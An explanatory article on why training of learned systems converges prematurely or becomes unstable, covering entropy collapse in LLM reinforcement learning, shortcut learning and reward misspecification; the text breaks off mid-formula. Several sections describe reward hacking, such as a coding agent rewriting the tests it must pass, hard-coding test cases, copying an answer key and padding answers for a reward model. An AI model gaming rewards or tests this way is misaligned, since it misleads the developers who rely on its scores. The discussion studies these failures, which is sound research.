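# Premature convergence and instability in optimising learned systems

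## What do premature convergence and instability mean in a learning system?

A learned system is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure, the optimiser, repeatedly changes them to raise or lower a measured quantity, called the objective. For a chess program the objective might be the share of games won, and for a speech recogniser the number of words it gets wrong. Premature convergence and instability are two ways training can fail. In premature convergence, training stops making useful progress even though another training method could reach a better solution. In instability, training oscillates, spikes or diverges instead of settling. Pairing the two helps organise a scattered literature, but it is not a standard taxonomy.

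### Gradient descent

Most large systems learn by gradient descent, and a program with a single parameter is enough to show how it works. Suppose the program predicts taxi fares by multiplying the distance in kilometres by a number w, and that a ride of one kilometre cost 3 euros. The objective is a loss, meaning a quantity to lower: here the squared error, (w − 3)². The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the parameter, 2(w − 3). Each update moves w against the slope:

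new w = w − η · 2(w − 3)

η is the step size, or learning rate. If w starts at 0 and η = 0.1, the first update moves w to 0.6 and the second to 1.08, and the error shrinks by a fifth each time. With η = 1.1, the first update overshoots the minimum at 3 and lands at 6.6, the second falls back to −1.32, and the error grows by 20 per cent each time. This is a simple form of instability, in which each step goes in the right direction but too far.

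The same rule applies to a large language model, which has billions of parameters. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, using a step size of one millionth. They used AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradient.

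### Reinforcement learning

The taxi program's output could be compared with the right answer, but in reinforcement learning the system gets only a score, called the reward, for what it did. The system's policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its actions or outputs. A rollout is one sampled attempt at a task.

Jia and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each maths problem. If two of the eight are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.25. A rollout's advantage is how much better it scored than the average for the same task, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. GRPO, a widely used method, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes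 the advantages to +1.73 and −0.58. If all eight rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. A policy that begins half its solutions with algebra and half with a diagram has an entropy of 0.69 over that choice, using natural logarithms. If training shifts the split to 90 and 10 per cent, the entropy falls to 0.33.

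Designers often try to limit such shifts by adding a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a reference policy (usually the model before reinforcement learning). The objective becomes the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The shift from 50–50 to 90–10 gives a divergence of 0.37. At β = 0.001, the value in the GRPO runs of Jia and colleagues, the penalty is less than 0.0004, which is negligible compared with the reward of 1 for a correct answer.

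### Two senses of settling too early

All successful training slows down eventually, so a flat curve does not by itself show that training has failed. Jia and colleagues call convergence premature, rather than natural, if training stops making useful progress while a different algorithm can reach a better solution. In their experiments, Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO averaged 59.87 per cent over five benchmarks, and 66.53 per cent when they computed the advantages differently but kept the same model and data. They ran each main configuration only once, so luck may account for part of the gap, but the average rose for all six methods they modified, on both models they tried.

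A policy should become more certain as it finds the right answers, so a fall in entropy does not by itself show that it has converged prematurely. *Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on training research agents that work through long material, therefore counts a fall in entropy as a collapse only when it is sustained and the reward has also stopped rising.

"A better solution" hides an ambiguity, though. Better by which measure?

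If a model trains on multiple-choice maths questions where B is correct 40 per cent of the time, a policy that always answers B earns an average reward of 0.4 without doing any maths. If training ends there, the policy is stuck below the best score the objective allows, and the shortfall is visible in the reward. If the answer key is in a file the model can open, a policy that copies from it earns 1.0. The reward then shows no shortfall, even though the policy doesn't solve the questions. Both policies are shortcuts, meaning behaviour that is easy to find and scores well without doing the intended task, or while doing it poorly. A better search method would help the policy stuck at 0.4 but not the copying policy, which already has the top score.

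The copying case arises because the reward is a proxy, a measurable objective used in place of what the designers want. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy in a way the designers did not intend. It can be much milder than opening an answer file. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives the example of long, confident-sounding answers that score well with a reward model (a model trained to score answers in place of human judges) but help the user no more than shorter ones.

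*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) expresses one common form of reward hacking in symbols. Ĵ is a policy's proxy score, and J is its performance as judged by an independent assessor. The warning sign is a training step at which Ĵ rises and J falls. The paper adds that this does not cover all reward hacking, because a policy may have the exploit from the start, or may raise its proxy score without changing the quality of its work.

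An unstable run can look converged if only one reward signal is monitored. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026), a biomedical question-answering system earned part of its reward from a checker, which in one configuration was the language model GPT-4o-mini. The checker's reward levelled off at around step 50, but answers became much shorter at about step 60, the system cut back its literature searches at about step 110, and its language began to drift at about step 140.

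### Three things called steepness

Explanations of both failures often blame an objective that is too steep or too detailed. Those words cover three different quantities.

One is curvature in parameter space, that is, how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. With many parameters the curvature depends on the direction of movement. The table of all second derivatives, the Hessian, records it, and the table's top eigenvalue is the curvature in the most curved direction. This number is the sharpness, λ. In the taxi example λ is 2. Replace the ride with one of ten kilometres for 30 euros and the loss becomes (10w − 30)². The best w is still 3, but λ is now 200, and the step size of 0.1 that worked before multiplies the error by −19 at every update. (Plain gradient descent on such a curve tolerates a sharpness of up to 2/η, here 20.)

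Steepness can also mean a large reward gap between two outputs, and this has no direct connection with the parameters. Under a KL penalty, the best possible policy gives each output a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(R/β), where R is the output's reward. Take two outputs with rewards r⁺ and r⁻. The odds between them are then the reference odds multiplied by exp(κ), with

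κ = (r⁺ − r⁻) / β

A gap of 1 with β = 0.5 gives κ = 2 and multiplies the odds by about 7.4. Jia and colleagues calculate that β = 0.001 gives κ = 1000 and a multiplier of about 2 × 10⁴³⁴. They call κ the "sharpness factor", but "sharpening factor" is a safer name because κ is easy to confuse with the sharpness λ. They point out that κ describes the idealised policy that training moves towards, not how fast an optimiser gets there.

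The remaining quantity is the number of distinctions a reward makes between answers. A pass-or-fail test makes one, because it has only two possible scores. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes rewards built from a rubric of K weighted criteria. The reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Ten equal criteria, each either met or not, give eleven possible scores. Because of the division, the top score is always 1, so adding criteria can make the reward more detailed without increasing the largest gap between scores.

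Multiplying every reward by ten, with β fixed, also makes κ ten times larger but adds no new distinctions. The curvature of the average reward grows tenfold too, unless the method divides the advantages by their standard deviation, which cancels the change of scale. The three quantities can change together or separately, so describing rewards as "steep" means little without specifying which quantity is meant.

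Lambert uses "stability" loosely when he warns of "a strong risk of losing stability when making the reward function more specific". His reason is that reinforcement learning is more likely to exploit a reward that forms a smooth surface. This is a concern about reward hacking, which does not by itself imply that training will oscillate or diverge.

### Where the two terms come from

Researchers in evolutionary computation used the term "premature convergence" long before anyone trained language models. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, each coded as a string of genes. It gives better candidates more offspring and mixes the genes of parents. *An Analysis of the Behavior of a Class of Genetic Adaptive Systems* (De Jong, 1975) found that even the simplest of these algorithms beat random search on a family of test functions, although chance effects inside the algorithms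 easily disturbed their performance. *Adaptive Selection Methods for Genetic Algorithms* (Baker, 1985) called premature convergence a common problem in the field.

In this case, the population converges. Baker used a measure of De Jong's, by which a gene has converged once at least 95 per cent of the population share one value for it. Once the whole population shares that value, mixing parents can no longer bring back the alternatives, and the best solution may have needed one of them. Baker traced the rapid loss of variety to "super individuals", candidates that score far above the average. In the standard scheme, a candidate's expected number of offspring is its score divided by the population's average, and the population's size is fixed. In a population of fifty, a candidate that scores ten times the average can therefore expect ten of the next generation's fifty places. Within a generation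 or two, its descendants may crowd out useful genes that had developed elsewhere in the population. One of Baker's countermeasures addressed large score gaps as the cause by allocating offspring by rank, regardless of how far ahead a candidate was.

Entropy in a policy is roughly like variety in a population. The analogy is imperfect because a population can lose a gene value entirely, whereas a policy only makes an output less probable, though at some point sampling hardly ever produces it.

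Instability has an older history, in feedback engineering. James Watt's steam engines carried a centrifugal governor from about the end of the 1780s. As the engine sped up, arms on a spinning shaft swung outwards and narrowed the steam valve. According to Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control*, friction in the mechanism could make the governor "hunt", so that the engine's speed swung around its target. In 1840 the astronomer George Airy, who wanted telescopes to follow a star as the Earth turned, showed by formal analysis that a feedback system of this kind can become unstable.

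Maxwell's *On Governors* (1868) sorts disturbances into four kinds. A disturbance may grow steadily, die away steadily, swing with growing amplitude or swing with shrinking amplitude, and only the two kinds that die away are acceptable. Maxwell also noted that strengthening a governor helps only up to a limit, beyond which the disturbance becomes "an oscillating and jerking motion". The engineer Fleeming Jenkin had built a governor with adjustable power, and adjustments made its regulation faster until the governor began to dance and the main shaft to jerk.

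The taxi program behaves in the same way. Its error shrinks steadily when the step size is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1 the error swings from side to side as it shrinks, and above 1 it swings and grows. Control engineers call the corresponding quantity gain, meaning how strongly a controller reacts to a given error. A feedback loop's stability margin is how much extra gain or delay it can have before it becomes unstable. Bissell recounts that, from 1932, Harry Nyquist of Bell Labs' criterion let engineers judge from measurements how close a loop was to instability, without a mathematical model of the loop.

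### Failures outside the pair

Training can disappoint without premature convergence or instability. It may just be slow. With a step size of 0.0001, the taxi program reaches only w = 0.54 after a thousand updates, but it is moving towards the right answer without oscillating. Overfitting is another separate problem, in which the system memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Lambert distinguishes this from over-optimisation, his term for pushing too hard on a proxy. In overfitting, the training and test scores measure the same task on different data, whereas in over-optimisation the system gets better at what the proxy measures, but the proxy was never quite the right measure.

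Other authors classify these failures differently. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts reward hacking alone into four levels by what the policy exploits. These include surface features of an answer, such as its length, the judge that scores it, and the environment, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests it has to pass. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook on reinforcement learning for language models, has separate chapters for collapse, for failures driven by the reward, for drift and contamination, and for infrastructure. The handbook also sorts failures by symptom, so that an engineer can start from what the dashboard shows. One of its entries, entropy that collapses and then explodes, involves both settling too early and failing to settle.

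## Why does an optimiser settle on a cheap solution?

In reinforcement learning, an optimiser can only reinforce behaviour that the system already produces. A common output has many chances to earn reward, and each reward makes it more probable, which gives it more chances. A better output that hardly ever appears gets almost no reinforcement. This loop follows from the way gradient methods adjust probabilities, so it can occur even when the reward is well designed.

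### The reinforcement loop

A language model gives each possible output a score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula. If output i has logit zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A real model does this one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the loop is easier to follow if each complete answer has a logit of its own. Let rᵢ be the reward for answer i, and let J be the average reward, Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ. A small increase in zᵢ raises pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Adding up what these changes do to the average reward gives the gradient:

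∂J/∂zᵢ = pᵢrᵢ − pᵢ Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ = pᵢ(rᵢ − J)

Each update therefore moves an answer's logit in proportion to pᵢ, the probability that the policy gives that answer, multiplied by how far the answer's reward lies above the average. The factor pᵢ creates the loop, because if two answers have the same above-average reward, the more common one gets the larger increase.

Suppose a model given a programming task usually fails, sometimes writes code that handles only the common cases, and very rarely writes a full solution. Its average reward at the start is 0.181.

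| Answer | Reward | Probability | Rate of change of logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0 | 0.699 | −0.1265 |
| Shortcut | 0.6 | 0.300 | +0.1257 |
| Full solution | 1 | 0.001 | +0.0008 |

The full solution beats the average by 0.819, roughly twice the shortcut's margin of 0.419. But the policy produces the shortcut 300 times as often, so the shortcut's logit grows about 150 times faster.

With exact gradients and a step size of 1, the shortcut's probability passes 90 per cent after 14 updates and 99 per cent after about 90. The full solution's probability rises slightly at first, as failures become less likely, then falls once the shortcut's probability exceeds 50 per cent. By the time the shortcut reaches 99 per cent, the full solution has fallen from 0.1 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. The average reward still rises throughout, reaching just under 0.6.

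### What exact gradients would eventually do

In principle, the shortcut's lead is temporary. Once failures are rare, the average reward is close to 0.6, and only the full solution's reward exceeds it. The full solution's logit therefore keeps growing, very slowly, until it overtakes the shortcut. In the example, the full solution's probability reaches a minimum near 0.00002 after about 34,000 updates, and the policy needs roughly 130,000 updates to switch, with the reward curve flat for nearly all of that time.

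Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that this kind of escape is general. With exact gradients, the gap between the policy's average reward and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. But escape can be slow, because their bound is also proportional to 1/c², where c is the lowest probability of the best answer during training. In a small example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, a policy that started with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 was close to the best answer after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy took more than 7,000 updates to get away from the second-best answer.

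In a single choice like this, starting with equal probabilities avoids the trap, because the best answer's probability then never falls below its starting value. Equal starting probabilities don't give this protection in tasks with many successive decisions. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a task with at most three actions in each state (the situation the learner faces). Even with exact gradients and equal starting probabilities, the number of updates the learner needs can grow faster than exponentially with the length of the task. This is because the task contains a chain of key states, and the learning time for each is at least about the 1.5th power of the time for the state two places earlier. Ignoring constants, if one key state takes 1,000 updates, the state two places later takes at least about 32,000,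 and the state two places after that at least about 5.6 million.

This worst case was designed to be slow, and ordinary tasks may be much faster. But it shows that a guarantee of eventually reaching the best policy can be useless in practice. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) gives the same intuition as the three-answer example, that progress becomes unreasonably slow when the best action's probability is close to zero.

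### What sampling can prevent

Real training estimates gradients from rollouts rather than computing them exactly, and eight rollouts from the starting policy have only a 0.8 per cent chance of including a full solution. If the policy follows roughly the path above, the chance of seeing even one full solution in the first 14 updates is about one in ten, and by then the shortcut has 90 per cent of the probability.

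Averaged over enough batches, sampled updates point in the same direction as the exact gradient, because a batch that contains a full solution produces an update large enough to make up for the batches without one. But most individual training runs don't sample a full solution early enough for that update to matter. Later, most batches provide no signal. Once the model takes the shortcut 99 per cent of the time, all eight rollouts take it in 92 per cent of batches, which leaves every advantage in those batches at zero.

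The natural policy gradient avoids slow growth by removing the factor pᵢ from the update, so that it adds η·rᵢ to each logit. With exact rewards, the full solution in the example would overtake the shortcut in 15 updates. With sampling, however, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that the method has a positive probability of converging to any available action, including the worst. They attribute this to a "vicious circle" between sampling and updating.

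Their proof uses the committal rate, which is how quickly the probability of all other actions shrinks if a policy happens to sample the same mediocre action at every step. Under the plain softmax gradient, that probability shrinks like 1/t. The chance that the streak lasts for ever is then a product of factors like 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, which tends to zero, so the policy is bound to try another action eventually. Under the natural gradient, the probability shrinks exponentially. If it starts at one half and halves at every step, the chance that the streak lasts for ever is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 and so on, which is about 29 per cent.

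Mei and colleagues derive a trade-off from this. Without outside information about which actions are best, a method cannot both converge faster than 1/t and be certain of finding the best policy. They apply the result to PPO, a popular method related to the natural gradient, and conclude that its users have to expect some failed runs and try several random seeds. The theorem assumes that rewards are positive and that no average is subtracted from them, so it doesn't carry over directly to GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward and therefore makes no update from a group of identical rollouts.

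*Small steps no more* (2025), a study of problems with a single decision, proved that plain softmax policy gradient with sampled updates eventually reaches the best action with probability 1 at any constant step size. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extended the result, under certain conditions, to policies whose logits are weighted sums of features. In the first paper's four-action experiments, all ten runs converged quickly at step sizes of 1 and 10. After a million updates, however, one of the ten runs at step size 100 was still far from the best reward, as were three of the ten at 1,000. Large early steps had pushed those policies almost entirely onto an inferior action, where the gradient is tiny. The paper leaves open exactly why larger steps make these plateaus longer.

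### The law linking entropy and reward

Language models have too many possible answers for anyone to track each one's probability, but entropy summarises how much variety is left. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured it in 11 open models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They chose maths and coding problems with checkable answers to avoid reward hacking, and trained the models on these without a KL penalty.

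Entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and continued towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates used up 73 per cent of the total fall in entropy and produced 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy. By update 800, both figures were above 90 per cent. A simple curve fitted the relation between accuracy R and entropy H, averaged per token:

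R = −a·exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. If, for example, a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, accuracy is 0.06 at an entropy of 1, 0.27 at 0.5 and 0.40 at zero. The same fall in entropy raises accuracy by less as entropy approaches zero, and accuracy cannot exceed b − a.

Cui and colleagues fitted the law to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to forecast performance over the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in coding. The curve stayed the same when they trained one model with three different algorithms. This suggests that the algorithms gained the same performance for the same loss of entropy, even though they computed advantages differently.

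Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the law may not be universal, since other teams saw different patterns with other models or with training data that the policy hadn't generated. The ceiling is also fitted to runs that all lose entropy, so it cannot show what would happen in a run that keeps it. Jia and colleagues add that averaging over runs makes the pattern look tidier than it is, and they treat low entropy as a symptom of premature convergence, not its cause.

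### Why entropy falls

Cui and colleagues also derived what determines the direction of entropy. For a softmax policy with separate logits and a small step size η, the change in one update is approximately

change in H ≈ −η · Cov(log p, p·A)

where A is the advantage and Cov is the covariance, taken over answers sampled from the policy. The covariance is positive when the answers that the policy already favours also tend to have higher advantages. Reinforcing them makes the policy more certain. Reinforcing a rare answer has the opposite effect.

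In the three-answer example, entropy first rises and then falls. At the start, failure is the most probable answer and has a negative advantage, so the covariance is −0.045 and entropy rises by about 0.045 in the first update. Once the shortcut's probability reaches 90 per cent, the covariance is +0.021 and entropy is falling. A model that is already reasonably good at a task starts in the second situation, so training mostly reinforces the answers it would already have given.

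In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, the measured covariance closely followed the fall in entropy and stayed positive throughout. It was higher for easy problems, where the model's confidence better predicts correctness. A few tokens accounted for much of the effect. In the first training step, the top 0.02 per cent had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 over all tokens. Cui and colleagues therefore designed remedies that restrain only those tokens.

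The formula assumes that changing one logit leaves the others alone, which is false for a neural network. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for shared parameters, with an added factor for how far the gradients of different outputs overlap. Advantage and log-probability remain the driving terms. The paper describes the collapse as a narrowing around solutions that the model favoured before reinforcement learning, at the expense of correct but less probable ones. The model often becomes more likely to succeed on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts.

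Petrenko and colleagues also found a cause unrelated to the task, which is rounding in common training software. PPO and GRPO limit how far an update can change a token's probability, typically to about 20 per cent, by clipping the ratio of the new probability to the old. The software rounds log-probabilities to a 16-bit format before it computes that ratio, which provably biases the ratio upwards. The policy tends to narrow as a result, because useful rare tokens reach the upper limit too soon and tokens losing probability get less protection from the lower limit.

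As the collapse proceeds, a model's confidence can also stop matching how often it is right. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that this miscalibration is stronger when the collapse is more severe.

### Losing variety through noise

The covariance formula describes a single update. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that, over many updates, random sampling can reduce variety even when no answer is better than another.

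A policy that chooses between two equally good answers can lose entropy by chance. It starts at 50–50, with an entropy of 0.693. One batch happens to contain more of the first answer, and an update that reinforces whatever was sampled moves the policy to 60–40. A move to 40–60 was equally likely, so the expected probability hasn't changed, but the entropy falls to 0.673 in either case. The next batch comes from the updated policy, so nothing pulls the probabilities back to 50–50 and the entropy losses accumulate. A small population of animals can lose a gene in the same way, without selection against it.

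Huang and colleagues proved more generally that when a model repeatedly samples its own answers and learns to imitate them, entropy falls in expectation, although individual updates may raise it. The proof requires that entropy, as a function of the parameters, curves downwards along every possible update, and a large network may not meet this condition everywhere.

Huang and colleagues then ran a test to separate the effect of noise from the usual explanation, the loop between frequency and reinforcement. They gave every answer a reward of −1, so that training pushed down common answers most often. If the loop fully explained the loss of entropy, entropy should rise in this test. If noise contributes, entropy should still fall on average, with rare but pronounced drops, and they observed such drops. In ordinary reinforcement learning, they found that subtracting an average from the rewards,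 which makes the updates less noisy, also slowed the loss of entropy. The runs reached similar training rewards.

Noise is therefore a plausible contributor, but reinforcement learning also systematically favours rewarded answers, and the experiments do not establish how much of the decline each causes. The two can easily act together. Chance may make one of several good answers more likely than the others, and reinforcement then makes it more likely still.

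Huang and colleagues also offer a partial explanation of the entropy–reward law, and it is less worrying than a loss of variety. Suppose a fraction ρ of a model's answers are correct. Total entropy is then

H = h(ρ) + ρ·H⁺ + (1 − ρ)·H⁻

where H⁺ is the entropy among correct answers, H⁻ the entropy among wrong ones, and h(ρ) the entropy of the split between right and wrong, which is never more than 0.693. There are usually more ways to be wrong than right, and in their experiments H⁻ was several times H⁺. If H⁺ is 10 and H⁻ is 40, a rise in accuracy from 30 to 70 per cent cuts the total from 31.6 to 19.6, even though the correct answers are as varied as before. Some of the entropy that a model "spends" on accuracy is therefore just the disappearance of its mistakes. That cannot explain why trained models often find fewer solutions over many attempts, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. For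 that, variety among the correct answers has to shrink too.

### The parallel in supervised learning

Supervised learning has no rollouts, and its training data contain the right answer for every example, whatever the network currently does. Networks still settle on shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2020 review by Geirhos and colleagues, collected many cases and defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail when conditions change. For instance, an image classifier may recognise cows by the grass behind them and miss a cow on a beach.

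*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2021) analyses one reason an optimiser settles on an easy solution. Once a network has learned an easy feature, it makes few errors on its training data. Errors drive the gradient, so little gradient remains for learning other features.

A model with two weights can show the effect. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, an obvious feature equal to y and a faint feature equal to 0.1y. The model multiplies the features by weights w₁ and w₂, which both start at zero, and adds the results. Under the standard logistic loss, training depends on the margin m = w₁ + 0.1w₂. Gradient descent raises w₁ in proportion to 1/(1 + exp(m)), which measures the model's remaining error, and raises w₂ a tenth as fast.

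By the time the margin reaches 5, w₁ is about 4.95 and w₂ about 0.5, so the faint feature contributes only 0.05 of the margin. The error has dropped from 0.5 to 0.0067, and both weights grow about 75 times more slowly than at the start. The model has almost stopped learning the faint feature, even though that feature predicts the label perfectly. If the obvious feature indicates the wrong label on a new example, the model's score is −4.9 times the true label, so it confidently predicts the wrong label.

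Depth can strengthen the bias. In a network with several layers, a feature's total influence depends on a product of weights, and the gradient for each weight contains the others as factors. A feature therefore grows faster once it has begun to grow, much as a common answer does in reinforcement learning. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann et al., 2024) tested whether models relied on an easily available feature or a more reliable one. Linear models showed relatively little bias towards the easy feature, but adding a single hidden layer produced it. Starvation in a linear model therefore explains only part of the bias in deep networks.

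Adding photographs of cows on beaches to a classifier's training data creates new errors, which restore the gradient for the neglected features. In reinforcement learning, adding harder tasks can also make the shortcut fail, but to escape it, the policy still has to produce a better answer before training can reinforce that answer.

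## Is reward hacking a failure of search or a fault in the reward?

Reward hacking can result from either a failure of search or a fault in the reward. Comparing the hack's score on the training objective with the score the intended solution would earn usually shows which. If the hack scores lower, the policy has not reached the best result the objective allows, and the hack can be removed by better search, meaning any change that finds higher-scoring behaviour under the same reward, such as more rollouts, wider exploration or a better update rule. If the hack scores higher, better search finds it more reliably, and only a change to the objective or the task will help.

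The three-answer programming example can show both cases if we vary the shortcut's reward, s, and keep the full solution's reward at 1. The natural policy gradient with exact rewards can serve as an example of good search. With a step size of 1, each update multiplies the odds of choosing the shortcut over the full solution by exp(s − 1).

| Shortcut's reward | Odds at the start | After 15 updates | After 30 updates |
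|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 300 to 1 | 0.74 to 1 | 0.002 to 1 |
| 1.0 | 300 to 1 | 300 to 1 | 300 to 1 |
| 1.2 | 300 to 1 | about 6,000 to 1 | about 121,000 to 1 |

A shortcut that earns a reward of 0.6 soon loses its lead, as before. But a shortcut that earns 1.2 increases its lead twentyfold in 15 updates. It might earn that much because the tests give a bonus for speed and it skips slow checks.

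At a reward of exactly 1, the two answers tie and the odds between them never change. The objective favours neither answer, so the one the model produced more often at the start stays ahead. Pass-or-fail tests easily create such ties because they give copied and honest answers the same score.

A comparison of a hack with the intended solution has to include everything that training maximises, such as a KL penalty. Suppose the hack gets a reward of 1.2, the intended solution gets 1, and the reference policy produces the hack a thousandth as often as the intended solution. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.05, the best policy multiplies the hack's odds by exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55, so the hack makes up only about 5 per cent of the two answers combined. With β = 0.001, the multiplier is exp(200), and the best policy almost always hacks. The reward has the same fault in both cases, but the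 stronger penalty keeps the hack rare.

### When the optimiser has done its job

When a hack scores at least as well as honest work, "misspecification" is a more accurate name than "hacking", which suggests that the policy has broken something. The optimiser searches for behaviour that earns a high reward, and the hack earns one. The designers' dislike of the result is not part of the training signal, so each time the hack scores well, an update makes it more probable.

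On this view, the behaviour that designers want is often only temporary. They start reinforcement learning from a model that mostly behaves well, penalise it for departing from that starting point, and patch exploits as they find them. These measures can make a better-scoring hack harder to reach, but any exploit they miss still scores better than the intended behaviour. Stronger optimisation has more chances to find it, and long tasks with many tools provide more ways to reach it. Adding a second model that checks the policy's work and penalises cheating helps, but it creates a new objective that also has gaps, because nobody can list every unacceptable solution in advance.

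Some hacks are still avoidable, because designers often know that a behaviour is wrong but fail to build that knowledge into the reward. For example, a checker that only compares the final answer with an answer key gives full marks to a model that copied the answer from a stolen key, even when anyone who read the transcript would notice.

### When search is still to blame

The misspecification argument does not explain every hack. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists hard-coding test cases and training on the test set among the things current AI models routinely do to score well. Hard-coding is a failure of search if the reward counts hidden tests, because a program that has memorised the visible cases will usually fail the hidden ones and score lower than a program that solves the problem. Training on the test set can reflect a fault in the reward, since a model trained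 this way may get every answer right, and no honest method can beat that score.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, point out that some well-known hacks are not optimal even for the proxy reward, because reinforcement learning often converges to inferior policies. Better optimisation may still not produce the intended behaviour. In their example, it led Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot long used as a test, to a cartwheel that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. Comparing the proxy rewards of a hack and the intended solution therefore shows which of the two a better search would favour, but a third behaviour might score higher than both.

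A fault in the reward can also cause a search problem that remains after the fault is corrected. Suppose the designers of the programming task notice after 15 updates that the shortcut receives a reward of 1.2, and cut that reward to zero. Only the full solution is now rewarded, but its probability has fallen from 0.1 per cent before training to about 0.017 per cent. The chance that a batch of eight rollouts contains a full solution has therefore dropped from 0.8 per cent to about 0.13 per cent.

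### How good does a proxy have to be?

Skalse and colleagues strictly define when a reward can be hacked. A proxy reward is hackable relative to the true reward, which is what the designers care about, if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy score while lowering the true one. The definition ignores the path that training takes, because real optimisers are too unpredictable for anyone to count on them avoiding such a switch.

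One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each reward is a list of three numbers, one for each room in that order, and the robot's score is the sum of the numbers for the rooms it cleans.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | A higher proxy score never comes with a lower true score |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Cleaning only the attic beats cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy |
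| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom beat the kitchen on the proxy, 2 to 1, but are worth 2.5 against 3 |

In this setting, a designer can safely leave out details if together they don't outweigh any single detail the proxy includes. A small change in the designer's values can break this condition. In the last two rows, the proxy is the same and only the value the designer places on the kitchen changes, from 2 to 3.

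The two safe rows also depend on the robot having only eight fixed plans. If it can act at random, the first row is unsafe too. A robot that cleans only the attic, on a random half of days, averages 0.5 on both rewards. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Switching from the kitchen plan to the random attic plan raises the proxy score from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the true score from 1 to 0.5.

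Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one gives every policy the same score. Their argument is short when policies may also depend on the past. Suppose two rewards never disagree, so that some policy is best for both and another is worst for both. The system can toss a weighted coin at the start and follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Raising λ from 0 to 1 raises both scores smoothly, so any other policy matches the mixture at some λ = a on the first reward and λ = b on the second. If a and b differ, a mixture halfway between them scores above that policy on one reward and below it on the other, which contradicts the assumption. So a must equal b for every policy, and the two rewards rank all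 policies alike.

The result holds even if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy. Any finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, but a neural network can vary its probabilities continuously, so its policies don't form a small finite set.

The theorem shows that a harmful switch between policies exists for almost any proxy. It does not establish whether training is likely to make that switch or how much harm would follow, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative. Since nearly every reward fails such a test, it is more useful in practice to ask how far designers can optimise a proxy before it stops helping.

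### Goodhart's law and the over-optimisation curve

Goodhart's law, formulated by the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975, is often quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In training, it predicts that raising a proxy first raises the true reward and later lowers it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human judgements on every trained policy would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

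The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They optimised in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning. The fitted curves were

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

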